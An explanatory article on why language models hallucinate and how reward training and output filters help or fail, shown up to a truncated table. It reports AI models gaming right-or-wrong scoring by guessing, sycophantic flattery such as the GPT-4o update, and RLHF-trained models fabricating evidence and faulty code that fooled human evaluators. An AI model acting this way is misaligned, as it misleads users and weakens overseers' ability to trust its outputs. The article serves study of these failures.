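# Reinforcement learning and output filters against language-model hallucination: how they work and where they fail

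## What is a hallucination, and why do language models produce them?

A hallucination is a plausible false or unsupported statement that a language model presents as fact. A language model is a program that learns to predict how a text continues by training on a very large body of text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. Their false statements tend to look just like their true ones, equally fluent and detailed. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 three times for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the paper's first author, telling it to answer only if it knew. The model gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

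Developers try to reduce such errors mainly by training models with rewards that favour true or suitably cautious answers, and by using filters to block or rewrite bad answers before users see them. A model trained to make fewer false claims may also decline questions it could have answered, or give vaguer answers, and a filter may block a true statement. How far these side effects can be avoided depends on what causes the errors.

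### Kinds of error

Researchers define hallucination differently. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a blog post that accompanied the paper, defines hallucinations as plausible but false statements. Horokh and Rizzo (2026), in *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them*, their notes on a lecture by Kalai at MIT, define the term more broadly as any false information a model outputs. Other researchers count any output that lacks support in the training data or the prompt, which is why the definition above includes unsupported claims.

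An intrinsic hallucination contradicts text the model was given, such as the user's question or a document it has to summarise. An extrinsic hallucination contradicts the training data or the outside world. Kalai's birthday is an extrinsic case. Kalai and colleagues produced an intrinsic one by asking DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". In ten trials it answered 2 or 3, although the word in the question contains only one. An output filter can check a summary against its document, but to check a birthday it must first find a source.

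Neither kind is the same as a lie. A liar believes a statement is false and makes it anyway in order to deceive, while a hallucination only has to be false and confidently stated. Popular accounts blur this distinction, as when IBM's *The hidden incentives driving AI hallucinations* describes "incentives for lying". The distinction is not perfectly clear, though. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026), which reviews explanations of hallucination, points to evidence that models carry usable internal signals of their own uncertainty, so a model can output an answer that its internal signals indicate is doubtful. "Guess" is often the better word for such an answer. Astral Codex Ten's *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations* would drop "hallucination" altogether, arguing that the word makes models seem mad when they are guessing, as a pupil does on a multiple-choice test.

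### From training text to finished answer

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of building a language model. It adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, so that the model assigns high probability to the text that actually comes next in a huge corpus. Statements in the corpus are not labeled true or false. The result, called a base model, continues text but does not yet behave like an assistant.

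Post-training turns the base model into an assistant that follows instructions and, ideally, does not state falsehoods. Much of it uses reinforcement learning, in which the model produces responses, a procedure gives each one a number called the reward, and an update to the weights makes high-reward responses more likely. The reward can come from an answer key or, in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), from a second model that predicts which answers people prefer.

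An output filter is a component outside the model that works after training and does not change the model's weights. It inspects an answer and passes, flags, rewrites or blocks it. Some filters look for a source that supports each claim. Others work without sources by asking the model the same question twice and withholding the answer if the two responses disagree.

### Why pretraining produces false statements

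False statements in the training text contribute to hallucinations, but Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech argue that a base model would produce errors even if every sentence in its corpus were true. Their proof relates generating valid text to classifying text as valid or invalid. A model that generates only valid text must in effect separate valid candidates from invalid ones, so generation is at least as hard as classification. Existing research on classification errors therefore also helps explain errors in generated text.

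Take all plausible strings of text and divide them into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors. Now set up a quiz, which the paper names Is-It-Valid. Half of its items come from the training distribution and are valid; the other half are errors drawn uniformly at random from E. Any language model can sit this quiz, because it assigns a probability to every string. Count a string as "valid" if its probability exceeds 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors, and as "error" otherwise. The theorem is then:

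error rate ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate in the quiz) − |V|/|E| − δ

The factor of 2 comes from two kinds of quiz mistake. One is rating a false string above the threshold. That string makes up 1/(2|E|) of the quiz, but the model generates it with a probability of more than 1/|E|, so the mistake adds at least twice as much to the generation error rate as to the quiz error rate.

Suppose instead that the model gives some valid strings a probability below the threshold, and that these strings make up a share b of the training text. They account for b/2 of the quiz. A model that matches its training data also places about b of its own output below the threshold. Very little of that output can be valid, since there are only |V| valid strings and each gets a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest consists of errors, so the rate of false output is again about twice the rate of quiz mistakes.

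The correction term |V|/|E| is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The term δ measures the gap between the share of the model's output above the threshold and the share of training text there. A small δ is a weak form of calibration that concerns the probabilities of whole strings, whereas calibration usually means that stated confidence matches how often the model is right. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero. If δ were large, scaling the probability of all the strings above the threshold up or down would fit the training text better, so training would not yet have reached its optimum.

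A good model classifies spelling and grammar correctly because they follow patterns, but birthdays are arbitrary, so it can't infer one that was missing from its training data. For such arbitrary facts, "Why Language Models Hallucinate" derives a lower bound on the error rate using an estimator by Alan Turing. The estimator uses the share of observations in a sample that occur exactly once to approximate the chance that the next observation will be new. If many birthdays appear once in the training data, many others probably don't appear at all. A model's error rate on such facts is therefore at least about the singleton rate, which is the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

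"About" covers some real subtractions. The full bound is:

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here N is the number of training examples and |E| is the number of wrong answers per question, which is 364 for a birthday. With a hundred million examples, the two middle terms subtract 0.5 and 1.5 percentage points, leaving 18% before subtracting δ. With one million examples, they subtract more than 12 points, leaving under 8%. The 20% figure therefore applies to very large corpora. For corpora of that size, it is also close to the best possible bound, because the paper describes a calibrated method whose error rate is about equal to the singleton rate.

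The singleton rate accounts for only one of several causes of hallucination. Models seldom err on the capitals of countries, which every corpus repeats. But they often invent books and articles, even though most publications are mentioned more than once. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) suggest in the peer-reviewed version of the paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, that poor representation may be the cause, because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database would. Letter counting is another case of unsuitable representation, because models process text in chunks of several letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out intermediate reasoning, spells the word letter by letter and counts correctly.

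These results don't make hallucination unavoidable in a finished product. The bound is restrictive only when δ is small, as it is for calibrated base models. Kalai and colleagues give a simple counterexample, a system that answers from a question-answer database and a calculator and replies "I don't know" to everything else. It never hallucinates, but its output looks nothing like the training text, so its δ is large and the theorem holds without constraining it. Adding "I don't know" to the corpus would not be enough, because the bound for arbitrary facts already allows for such replies in the training data. The model has to abstain more often than abstentions appear in its training text. That requires post-training, which tends to move models away from the base model's calibration anyway.

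### Why right-or-wrong grading favours guessing

Post-training can teach a model to abstain, but finished models still guess. "Why Language Models Hallucinate" attributes this to the benchmarks developers use to compare models. Most give one point for a right answer and none for anything else, so guessing always has a higher expected score than leaving a blank. Even a random guess at someone's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point. The paper examines ten influential benchmarks and finds that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The exception, WildBench, scores responses to real user chats from 1 to 10, and its rubric may still place an abstention (3 or 4) below a fair answer that contains hallucinations (5 or 6). Better knowledge or web search does not remove the incentive to guess, because the answers to some questions cannot be found.

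Penalizing errors can make abstaining score better than guessing. Suppose a correct answer scores 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −L, and let p be the probability that the model's best answer is right. Answering then has an expected score of p − (1 − p)L, which is above zero only if p > L/(1 + L). Setting L = t/(1 − t) makes the right-hand side equal t, so answering is worthwhile exactly when confidence exceeds a chosen threshold t.

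For t = 0.5 the penalty is 1, for t = 0.75 it is 3, and for t = 0.9 it is 9. (The 2025 preprint gives 2 for t = 0.75, an error that the 2026 version corrects; a penalty of 2 would put the threshold at two thirds.) With L = 0 the threshold is zero, so the best strategy is again to guess at every question. The same arithmetic applies when the score is used as a training reward with separate values for right answers, abstentions and errors.

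Penalties of this kind are old, and some school examinations use them. Kalai and colleagues add that each question should state its penalty, which they call an open rubric. A model could then guess when a wrong answer carries no penalty and abstain when the penalty is high, and testing it at several penalty levels would show whether it does. They concede that real users rarely state a confidence threshold, so tests without one are closer to ordinary use.

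### Three rates instead of one

A test that separates wrong answers from abstentions needs three numbers, which sum to 100%: the share of questions the model answered correctly (accuracy), the share it answered wrongly (the error rate), and the share on which it abstained. SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, grades answers this way. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* describes the ideal as many correct answers with as few incorrect ones as possible, which implies that one number cannot rank models.

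OpenAI used SimpleQA to compare two of its 2025 models, o4-mini and the newer gpt-5-thinking-mini. The last two columns below show points per 100 questions, calculated by applying the penalties derived above to OpenAI's rates.

| Model | Correct | Abstained | Wrong | Score, penalty 1 | Score, penalty 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 52% | 26% | −4 | −56 |
| o4-mini | 24% | 1% | 75% | −51 | −201 |

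o4-mini's accuracy is two points higher than the other model's. With any penalty for wrong answers above about 0.04, the other model scores higher, and at a penalty of 1 it leads by 47 points. Both scores are negative at that penalty, so a program that answered "I don't know" to every question would beat both models. A model can have a low error rate because it answers correctly or because it often declines to answer, so the error rate has to be read alongside the abstention rate.

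In a later run, Kalai and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini and o4-mini the same questions again. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right, abstained on 63.2% and got 20.8% wrong; the figures for o4-mini were 20.6%, 2.6% and 76.8%. The researchers then added an open rubric with no penalty for wrong answers, so guessing could only help a model's score. GPT-5-mini almost stopped abstaining. Its accuracy rose to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's 20.2%, and its error rate rose to 76.7%. It got only about 9% of the questions it had previously skipped right. The newer model could therefore answer about as many questions correctly as the older one, and most of the difference between their earlier results came from how often they guessed.

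The same paper tests whether measuring accuracy would discourage a developer from adopting a remedy. It applies a simple consistency filter to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model generates two answers, judges whether they agree, and abstains if they do not. Accuracy fell for all four, from 71% to 61% for Gemini 3 Pro and from 49% to 36% for Grok 4, so a developer judging by accuracy would have rejected the filter. When scoring included a penalty of 1 point per error, all four models improved with the filter, and GPT-5 rose from 0.05 to 0.28 points per question.

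When the questions included the scoring rule, the filtered versions scored higher at every penalty, including zero. The zero-penalty result is weaker evidence for the filter, because there the authors replaced it with a procedure that picks the better of two answers.

### Validity against breadth

Separate theoretical work examines whether a model can avoid invalid output without narrowing what it produces. *Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) describes a game in which an adversary picks a "language", meaning any set of valid strings, from a known and possibly infinite list and reveals its strings one by one. From some point on, the generator must output only new strings that belong to the language. The paper proves that a generator can always achieve this, but the method it uses may restrict the output to an ever smaller part of the language.

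Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas examined that drawback in *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2025). Kalai and colleagues summarise the two works as showing that, for broad classes of languages, any model that generalises beyond its training data will either produce invalid outputs or suffer mode collapse, a failure to produce the full range of valid ones. The analogous choice for a chatbot is between making some false statements and being unable to produce many true ones.

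The trade-off between validity and breadth assumes that the generator receives only valid strings, as a model does in pretraining. Kalavasis and colleagues also proved that, for any countable list of languages, a generator can achieve both if it also receives negative examples, which are strings labelled as outside the language. A rating that marks an answer as false is a negative example. This is a formal reason to expect feedback in post-training to help, although the theorem applies only in the limit and does not establish how much feedback a real model would need.

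Labels also don't help with facts that have no pattern. The Is-It-Valid quiz already contains labelled errors, and the lower bound still holds. OpenAI compares this to training an image classifier to tell a pet's birthday from its photograph, which would fail however many labelled photographs were used. For such facts, feedback has to teach the model when to abstain.

### Objections to the account

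Some critics think hallucination has a deeper cause than incentives. *Stemming Hallucination in Language Models Using a Licensing Oracle* (2025) argues that the transformer, the neural-network design behind today's language models, makes hallucination inevitable, and cites a 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues. Xu and colleagues define a hallucination as any mismatch between a model and a computable function that gives the true answers, and show that no model can match every such function on all inputs. By that definition, an abstention is also a mismatch unless the true function itself returns one. The proof therefore rules out a model that answers every question correctly, but not one that answers some correctly and declines the rest. Kalai and colleagues have the latter kind in mind, so the two results conflict less than their headline claims suggest. The 2025 paper also argues that transformers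 relate words to one another without the grounding that human understanding has, but this argument is philosophical, and the statistical bound does not depend on the architecture.

*Innovation* (2026) makes the narrower, mathematical complaint that the lower bounds in Kalai and Vempala's 2024 paper weaken as the training corpus grows. Using the same framework, it concludes that hallucination nearly coincides with what it calls innovation.

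Others accept the incentive argument but question how much it explains. Duke University Libraries' *It's 2026. Why Are LLMs Still Hallucinating?* (2026) lists benchmarks as one of four causes and notes that fixing them would still leave inaccurate training data. Kalai and colleagues concede this, since false training data can only add to their bound. Storchan (2026), in *IA : le modèle économique de ChatGPT repose sur les hallucinations*, reads the paper as both a technical contribution and a corporate position that lowers OpenAI's promise from an infallible source to a working aid with search tools. He also interprets OpenAI as saying that hallucinations are inherent in language models, which is not quite its stated view. In its post, the company lists "hallucinations are inevitable" as a misconception.

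The evidence is thinnest on the link between benchmarks and behaviour. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes that Kalai and colleagues name both missing knowledge and bad incentives as causes but never separate them experimentally. It proposes separating them by comparing questions about obscure but real things with questions that have no answer. The model's recall is about equally poor in both cases, but the honest reply differs. The paper aims to complement the theory, not correct it.

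The consistency-filter experiment shows that accuracy would penalise a useful remedy, but not whether any company has dropped one for that reason. OpenAI itself released gpt-5-thinking-mini, which abstains on half of SimpleQA and scores below its predecessor on accuracy, so leaderboard pressure is evidently not decisive.

Kate Soule, who manages IBM's Granite models, told IBM that a model that says "I don't know" to every question is not very useful either. In the same article, Vempala warned that a lighter penalty for "I don't know" during pretraining might have other undesirable consequences.

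*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) points out that a model can be well calibrated on average and still be poor at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. For example, a model that assigns 60% confidence to every answer and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but no confidence threshold can remove its errors without also removing its correct answers. A model that separates the two poorly can reach a low error rate only by abstaining on a prohibitive share of questions. The paper therefore recommends that researchers plot how much usefulness a method loses at each error rate, and claim an improvement only if the method keeps more useful answers than the alternative at the same error rate.

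## Does training on human preferences make answers more truthful?

Much of the post-training of chat assistants is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The reward depends on which answers people prefer, so a true answer gets a higher reward than a false one only if the people comparing them notice the difference and care about it.

### From comparisons to a reward

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) described the best-known version of the method in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models. About 40 hired contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3, a base model, to imitate those answers on about 13,000 prompts. This step is called supervised fine-tuning.

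Next, the contractors ranked between four and nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine responses contains 36 pairwise comparisons. From these comparisons a second network, the reward model, learned to give each response a number r, so that the gap between two numbers predicts which response a person would pick:

probability that a rater prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(r_B − r_A))

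A gap of zero predicts an even split, and a gap of 1 in A's favour predicts that 73% of raters choose A.

In the last step the language model answers prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) shifts the weights towards answers with high scores. A penalty keeps the model near its starting point. PPO maximises the average of:

r(answer) − β × ln(new probability of the answer / starting probability)

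The penalty reduces an answer's reward as the model being trained becomes more likely than the supervised model to give that answer. The number β sets the strength of the penalty and was 0.02 for InstructGPT.

The penalty matters because the reward model is only a rough guide to what people want. Ouyang and colleagues tested reward models on contractors whose rankings they had left out of training, and the models predicted about 70% of the choices. The contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. Optimizing hard for such a proxy first improves the quality developers care about and then makes it worse, a pattern that the RLHF Book's *Lecture 9* calls over-optimization.

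This procedure favours truthful answers only when the contractors judge them to be better, and their judgement depends on their instructions. For the training data, Ouyang and colleagues told them to put helpfulness above truthfulness. For the final tests, the researchers put truthfulness and harmlessness first, so they judged InstructGPT by qualities they had ranked below helpfulness when collecting its training data.

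### How a small preference becomes a habit

Suppose a user asks when a little-known bridge opened, and the model has two possible answers. "Probably 1931, but I'm not certain" is right, and "It opened in 1934" is wrong. Before RLHF, the model gives the hedged answer 70% of the time and the wrong one 30%. The raters don't know the date, and 60% of them prefer the answer that sounds sure. The reward model fits their choices by scoring the wrong answer higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

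The probabilities that maximise PPO's objective are each answer's starting probability multiplied by e^(r/β), then rescaled to sum to one. With β = 0.2, the odds of the wrong answer rise by a factor of 7.6, from 0.43 to 3.25, so the model gives it 76% of the time. The table repeats the calculation for other values of the penalty β. Its last column assumes that enough raters look up the date for 60% to prefer the right answer.

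| Penalty weight β | Share of wrong answers if 60% of raters prefer the wrong one | Share of wrong answers if 60% prefer the right one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39% | 22% |
| 0.2 | 76% | 5% |
| 0.02 | over 99.9% | under 0.1% |

Real training stops before it reaches this optimum, and a reward model fits thousands of questions at once, so the effect on any one question will be less extreme. But the example shows how a modest majority among raters can become near-certainty in the model. The model has also learned that answers without hedges score better, without learning anything about bridges, and it may then drop hedges from other answers that needed them.

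Increasing the penalty weight β would limit the damage, but Ouyang and colleagues found that this significantly reduced the reward that RLHF is meant to increase.

### What the early models showed

The InstructGPT paper reports that GPT-3 made up information in 41% of its responses to closed-domain tasks, such as summarising a supplied text, against 21% for InstructGPT. That comparison covers supervised fine-tuning and RLHF together. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), the post that announced the models, came with a results table that separates them. OpenAI gives these figures there:

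| | GPT-3 | Supervised model | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made-up information (lower is better) | 41.4% | 7.8% | 17.2% |
| TruthfulQA score (higher is better) | 22.4% | 20.6% | 41.3% |
| Appropriate for a customer assistant | 81.1% | 88.0% | 90.2% |

The post's hallucination rate for InstructGPT, 17.2%, is lower than the paper's 21%, which pools models of three sizes. By either figure, the supervised model made things up less than half as often as InstructGPT, which had also gone through RLHF. Contractors nevertheless judged InstructGPT's answers slightly more appropriate.

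This does not prove that RLHF caused the extra fabrication. The researchers trained the supervised model for 16 passes over the demonstrations, but started RLHF from a version trained for only two passes with some pretraining text mixed in. The supervised model may also have fabricated less because its answers were shorter. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that it gave very short or degenerate responses on a separate toxicity test.

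On TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite popular misconceptions, the gain came entirely from RLHF. The model probably did not improve by learning new facts, since OpenAI said the whole procedure used less than 2% of the computation and data used in pretraining and described it as unlocking abilities the model already had. Raters can mark down a common myth if they recognise it, but a detail added to a summary is harder to spot because they have to compare the summary with its source line by line.

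GPT-4 showed a similar split a year later. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the model scored 19 percentage points above the latest GPT-3.5 chat model on OpenAI's internal factuality tests. Both were finished chat models, so that gain is weak evidence about the effect of RLHF. The TruthfulQA results are more informative. The GPT-4 base model was only slightly better than GPT-3.5, and the large improvement came after RLHF, although OpenAI had not checked whether the test questions had leaked into the RLHF data.

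The GPT-4 technical report plots the model's confidence in multiple-choice answers, meaning the probability it assigns to an option, against its accuracy before and after post-training. The base model's confidence closely matched its accuracy, and post-training weakened the match. Post-training made GPT-4 better at avoiding familiar falsehoods, but it also made the model's probabilities a less reliable guide to when it was wrong.

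### Raters favour agreement

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to match the user's views at the expense of the truth. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found it in all five assistants they tested, across four kinds of writing task. They looked for a cause in existing preference data and found that responses matching the user's views were more likely to be preferred. Both people and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one, and optimising answers against a reward model sometimes made them less truthful.

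Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) point out in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that the human studies prompted the model to deceive people. Those studies show that people can fall for a sycophantic answer, but not how often ordinary training produces answers that persuasive.

*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 saved versions of models from five open families, from the base model through to release. Base models rarely dropped a stated answer when the user objected, but every post-trained version did so to some degree. Some of these versions had received only supervised fine-tuning, so preference comparisons cannot be the whole cause of this behavior.

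Yao and colleagues also found that when the objection suggested a different answer, most post-trained models gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones. When a model changes its answer, the user therefore learns little about whether the first one was doubtful.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) explains how biased comparisons produce a biased reward, and how training on that reward makes the model agree with users more than it did before. The reasoning is the same as in the bridge calculation, with agreement in place of confident wording. The paper proposes a correction to training that prevents any rise in agreement with the user's stance while staying as close as possible to the ordinary RLHF result.

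Sycophancy is difficult to measure. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) reviewed the literature in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* and identified five main ways of measuring it. They object that these studies do not examine how people perceive the answers, even though sycophancy is a notion about people.

The clearest case in a deployed product is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI released in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions, and OpenAI began withdrawing it on 28 April. In its first statement, which Willison (2025) quotes, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

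OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave a fuller account. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the update. The model did well on standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and sided with the users. Users' approval was a poor way to detect the sycophancy because it had helped to cause it. OpenAI's account covers tone and emotional validation but has no figures on whether factual errors rose.

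### Reward models favour stated confidence

*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) compared versions of two open models from before and after preference training. Each version was asked multiple-choice questions and told to rate its confidence from 0 to 10. The ratings varied widely before preference training but were mostly high after it.

To find out why, the researchers tested the reward models on pairs of answers in which people had already marked one as better, adding a random confidence score to each answer. When two copies of the same answer carried different scores, the reward models consistently preferred the copy with a high score (7 to 10) to the one with a low score (0 to 3), whether the answer was good or bad. When the better answer carried the low score and the worse answer the high one, the reward models chose the worse answer much more often than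 before.

Leng and colleagues propose two repairs. One trains the reward model further, so that it prefers high confidence on answers people chose and low confidence on answers people rejected. The other leaves the reward model alone and changes how PPO uses its score:

adjusted reward = r + 2 × (r − running average of recent rewards) × (stated confidence − 0.5)

Here r is the score of the answer with its confidence statement removed, and confidence runs from 0 to 1. A stated confidence of 0.9 adds 0.8 to the reward if the answer scores one point above the running average, and subtracts 0.8 if it scores one point below.

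Both repairs reduced the gap between stated confidence and accuracy on two small open models across six datasets, and accuracy was similar to or better than it was with ordinary PPO. On a set of school mathematics problems, retraining the reward model cut one model's calibration error by 6.44 percentage points and raised its accuracy by 2.73 points.

Neither repair uses an answer key, which saves work but limits what they can correct. Both use a high rating from people or the reward model as a substitute for correctness. In the bridge example, the reward model scores the wrong date above the right one, so the second repair would give the language model extra reward for stating the wrong date with 90% confidence.

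Raters' bias can also depend on their instructions. InstructGPT sometimes hedged too much. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was no way to predict this accurately and listed factors such as the cannonball's density. Ouyang and colleagues suspect they caused this by instructing contractors to reward epistemic humility. The contractors probably rewarded hedging whether or not it was warranted, and the reward model learned to do the same.

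### Wrong answers become more convincing

A careful reader can see sycophancy and overconfidence, but Wen and colleagues asked whether RLHF can also make errors harder to find. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer two-option questions about passages of about 5,000 tokens (word pieces) and to argue for its answers. A second model of the same size wrote programs.

For the reading questions, the researchers used two reward models. One was trained to imitate people's verdicts on such arguments, and the other was trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. The programming reward depended only on whether a program passed the two simplest tests, because the researchers had seen evaluators rely on a few simple ones.

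They then paid 35 experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience to judge outputs from before and after RLHF, without revealing which was which. Readers had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. Programmers had ten minutes and could run the code. The false-approval rate in the table is the share of wrong outputs that evaluators accepted as correct, on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

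| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | False approvals, before → after | Evaluators' error rate, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena | 9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Evaluators approved more outputs in every case, but the share of correct outputs hardly changed. Lack of effort does not explain this, since the readers used their full three minutes both times and the programmers spent slightly longer on the later outputs.

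The reading model invented evidence for wrong answers both before and after RLHF. Before RLHF, some of this evidence was nonsensical, and some arguments switched from defending one option to defending the other. After RLHF, the arguments were more consistent, and one evaluator cited statistics the model had fabricated as the reason for agreeing with it. The programming model produced faulty programs that were harder to read but passed the evaluators' own tests.

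A control experiment suggests that the reward was the cause. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead of apparent correctness, accuracy improved and wrong outputs misled people far less often.

The study used small models from 2023, two kinds of task and strict time limits, so its percentages do not apply to current assistants. Even those limits allowed more time than some real feedback gets. According to the paper, that feedback comes from anonymous users who may spend about a minute on a comparison.

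### Better raters, written rules and factuality rewards

Giving raters more time and better tools could address these failures, but more time was not enough in Wen and colleagues' experiment. Their first reward for the reading task was based on verdicts from people who had no time limit, yet training on it still raised false approvals by 24 percentage points.

Tools could help more, because they let raters check claims they otherwise couldn't. A rater who can search the web would find the date of the bridge. OpenAI's WebGPT, which Ouyang and colleagues suggest combining with RLHF, cites web pages so that raters can compare a claim with its source. Other researchers give raters a second model that criticises the answer or argues the other side. Wen and colleagues note that most of these methods have not been tested on subtle, misleading errors, which are the ones that matter here.

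AI feedback replaces the human rater with a language model, often one that applies written principles. The model can read a 5,000-token passage in seconds, so time is no longer the constraint, but it may still share people's biases. Sharma and colleagues found that both people and reward models prefer sycophantic answers, and Leng and colleagues found that reward models prefer answers that state confidence. Those reward models were trained on preference comparisons, so the findings are only indirect evidence about a model that applies written principles.

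Written rules did not prevent sycophancy in the one deployed case with a detailed account, OpenAI's GPT-4o update. The Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy when the update was released. OpenAI says it also considers agreement with the Model Spec when choosing reward signals, along with correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer. A rule or a correctness reward can lose its effect when developers add another reward that conflicts with it.

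After the rollback, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat hallucination as a reason to block a launch. Until then, it had used hallucination tests mainly to track progress. It did not give error rates that outsiders could use to judge the promise. The problem persists, at least in open models. In October 2026, Yao and colleagues found capitulation in every post-trained version they tested.

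Developers can add a separate factuality reward for true claims, whether or not a rater likes them, and can use automatic fact checks to decide which of two answers the model should prefer. But a model can get its facts right and still express too much or too little confidence. *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (2024) found that rewarding wording that conveys the right degree of certainty gave significantly better calibration than a factuality reward, with equal or higher accuracy. This calibration reward brought a small model close to GPT-4's calibration, even though the small model got far more facts wrong.

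Developers may also be able to recover some of the calibration a model loses in post-training. *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) uses the base model to correct the post-trained model's confidence without changing its weights. According to the paper, better calibration may lead users to trust answers that are still wrong.

Of these replies, rewarding correctness itself has the most direct evidence, since Wen and colleagues saw accuracy rise and false approvals fall far below the RLHF level. But their reward needed an answer key for every question and a full set of tests for every program, and much of what people ask a chatbot has neither.

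## Why can rewarding correct answers increase guessing?

Developers can reward correct answers in mathematics and programming without asking a rater, because these fields have answer keys and tests that most chatbot questions lack. This method, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, is a standard way to build reasoning models, which write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. It doesn't reward flattery or confident wording, but it doesn't reward an honest "I don't know" either.

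### What happens to an abstention in training

The model attempts a problem, and a program compares its final answer with the key or runs its code against tests. A correct result earns 1 and anything else earns 0, which makes this a correctness-only reward. Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, describe how a common algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), turns these rewards into updates. The model attempts each problem several times, and each attempt gets a number called its advantage:

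advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and attempts with a negative one less likely.

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a problem it cannot solve. One is a lucky correct guess, six are wrong guesses, and one is "I don't know". The mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so the lucky guess gets an advantage of +2.65, while the abstention and each wrong guess get −0.38. The seven guesses, including the lucky one, have an average advantage of +0.05, which is higher than the abstention's −0.38. If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from them.

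An abstention can therefore never get a positive advantage, and it gets a negative one whenever another attempt succeeds. The tendency to answer carries over to the next problem, even though the lucky answer itself is useless there. Guessing is the best strategy under right-or-wrong scoring, as shown earlier for benchmarks, and here training pushes the model towards it.

### The hallucination tax

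In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) measured this effect with unanswerable problems, which they made by having OpenAI's o3-mini rewrite competition mathematics problems in one of five ways. The examples below come from their instructions to o3-mini.

| Change | Example |
|---|---|
| Delete key information | Parents pledge money for each kilometre of a race, but the problem no longer gives its length |
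| Make key information ambiguous | "20 white pebbles" becomes "more than 20 white pebbles" |
| Add an unrealistic condition | A machine produces 30 cans every 0 minutes |
| Ask about an unrelated object | Three children share marbles, and the question asks how many a fourth child has |
| Delete the question | "How old is Jennifer's sister now?" becomes "How?" |

The researchers trained four small open models (Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct) on about 40,000 ordinary competition problems. With every question, they instructed the model to reply "I don't know" if it did not know the answer. The refusal rate is the share of unanswerable questions that the models answered this way.

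Refusal rates fell for all four models on all three test sets of unanswerable questions, in some cases by more than 80%. Most ended below 10%. On UMWP, a set of word problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's refusal rate fell from 30% to 8%. Refusals were not common before training, so training mostly removed an ability that was already weak.

One such error came from an altered math problem. In the original, someone writes consecutive whole numbers starting from 1 on a blackboard and erases one, and the remaining numbers average 35 7/17. The altered version omits the starting number. A model with standard training assumed there were 18 numbers and answered 37. Its algebra was correct, but nothing in the problem supported the assumption.

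### Mixing in unanswerable problems

Shi and colleagues then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones, for which they rewarded only "I don't know". Each cell in the table gives the result for standard training first, then for training with the 10% mix. The two middle columns show refusal rates on unanswerable questions, and the last two show accuracy on solvable problems.

| Model | Refusals, word problems (UMWP) | Refusals, factual questions (SelfAware) | Accuracy, school problems (GSM8K) | Accuracy, competition problems (AMC23) |
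|---|---|---|---|---|
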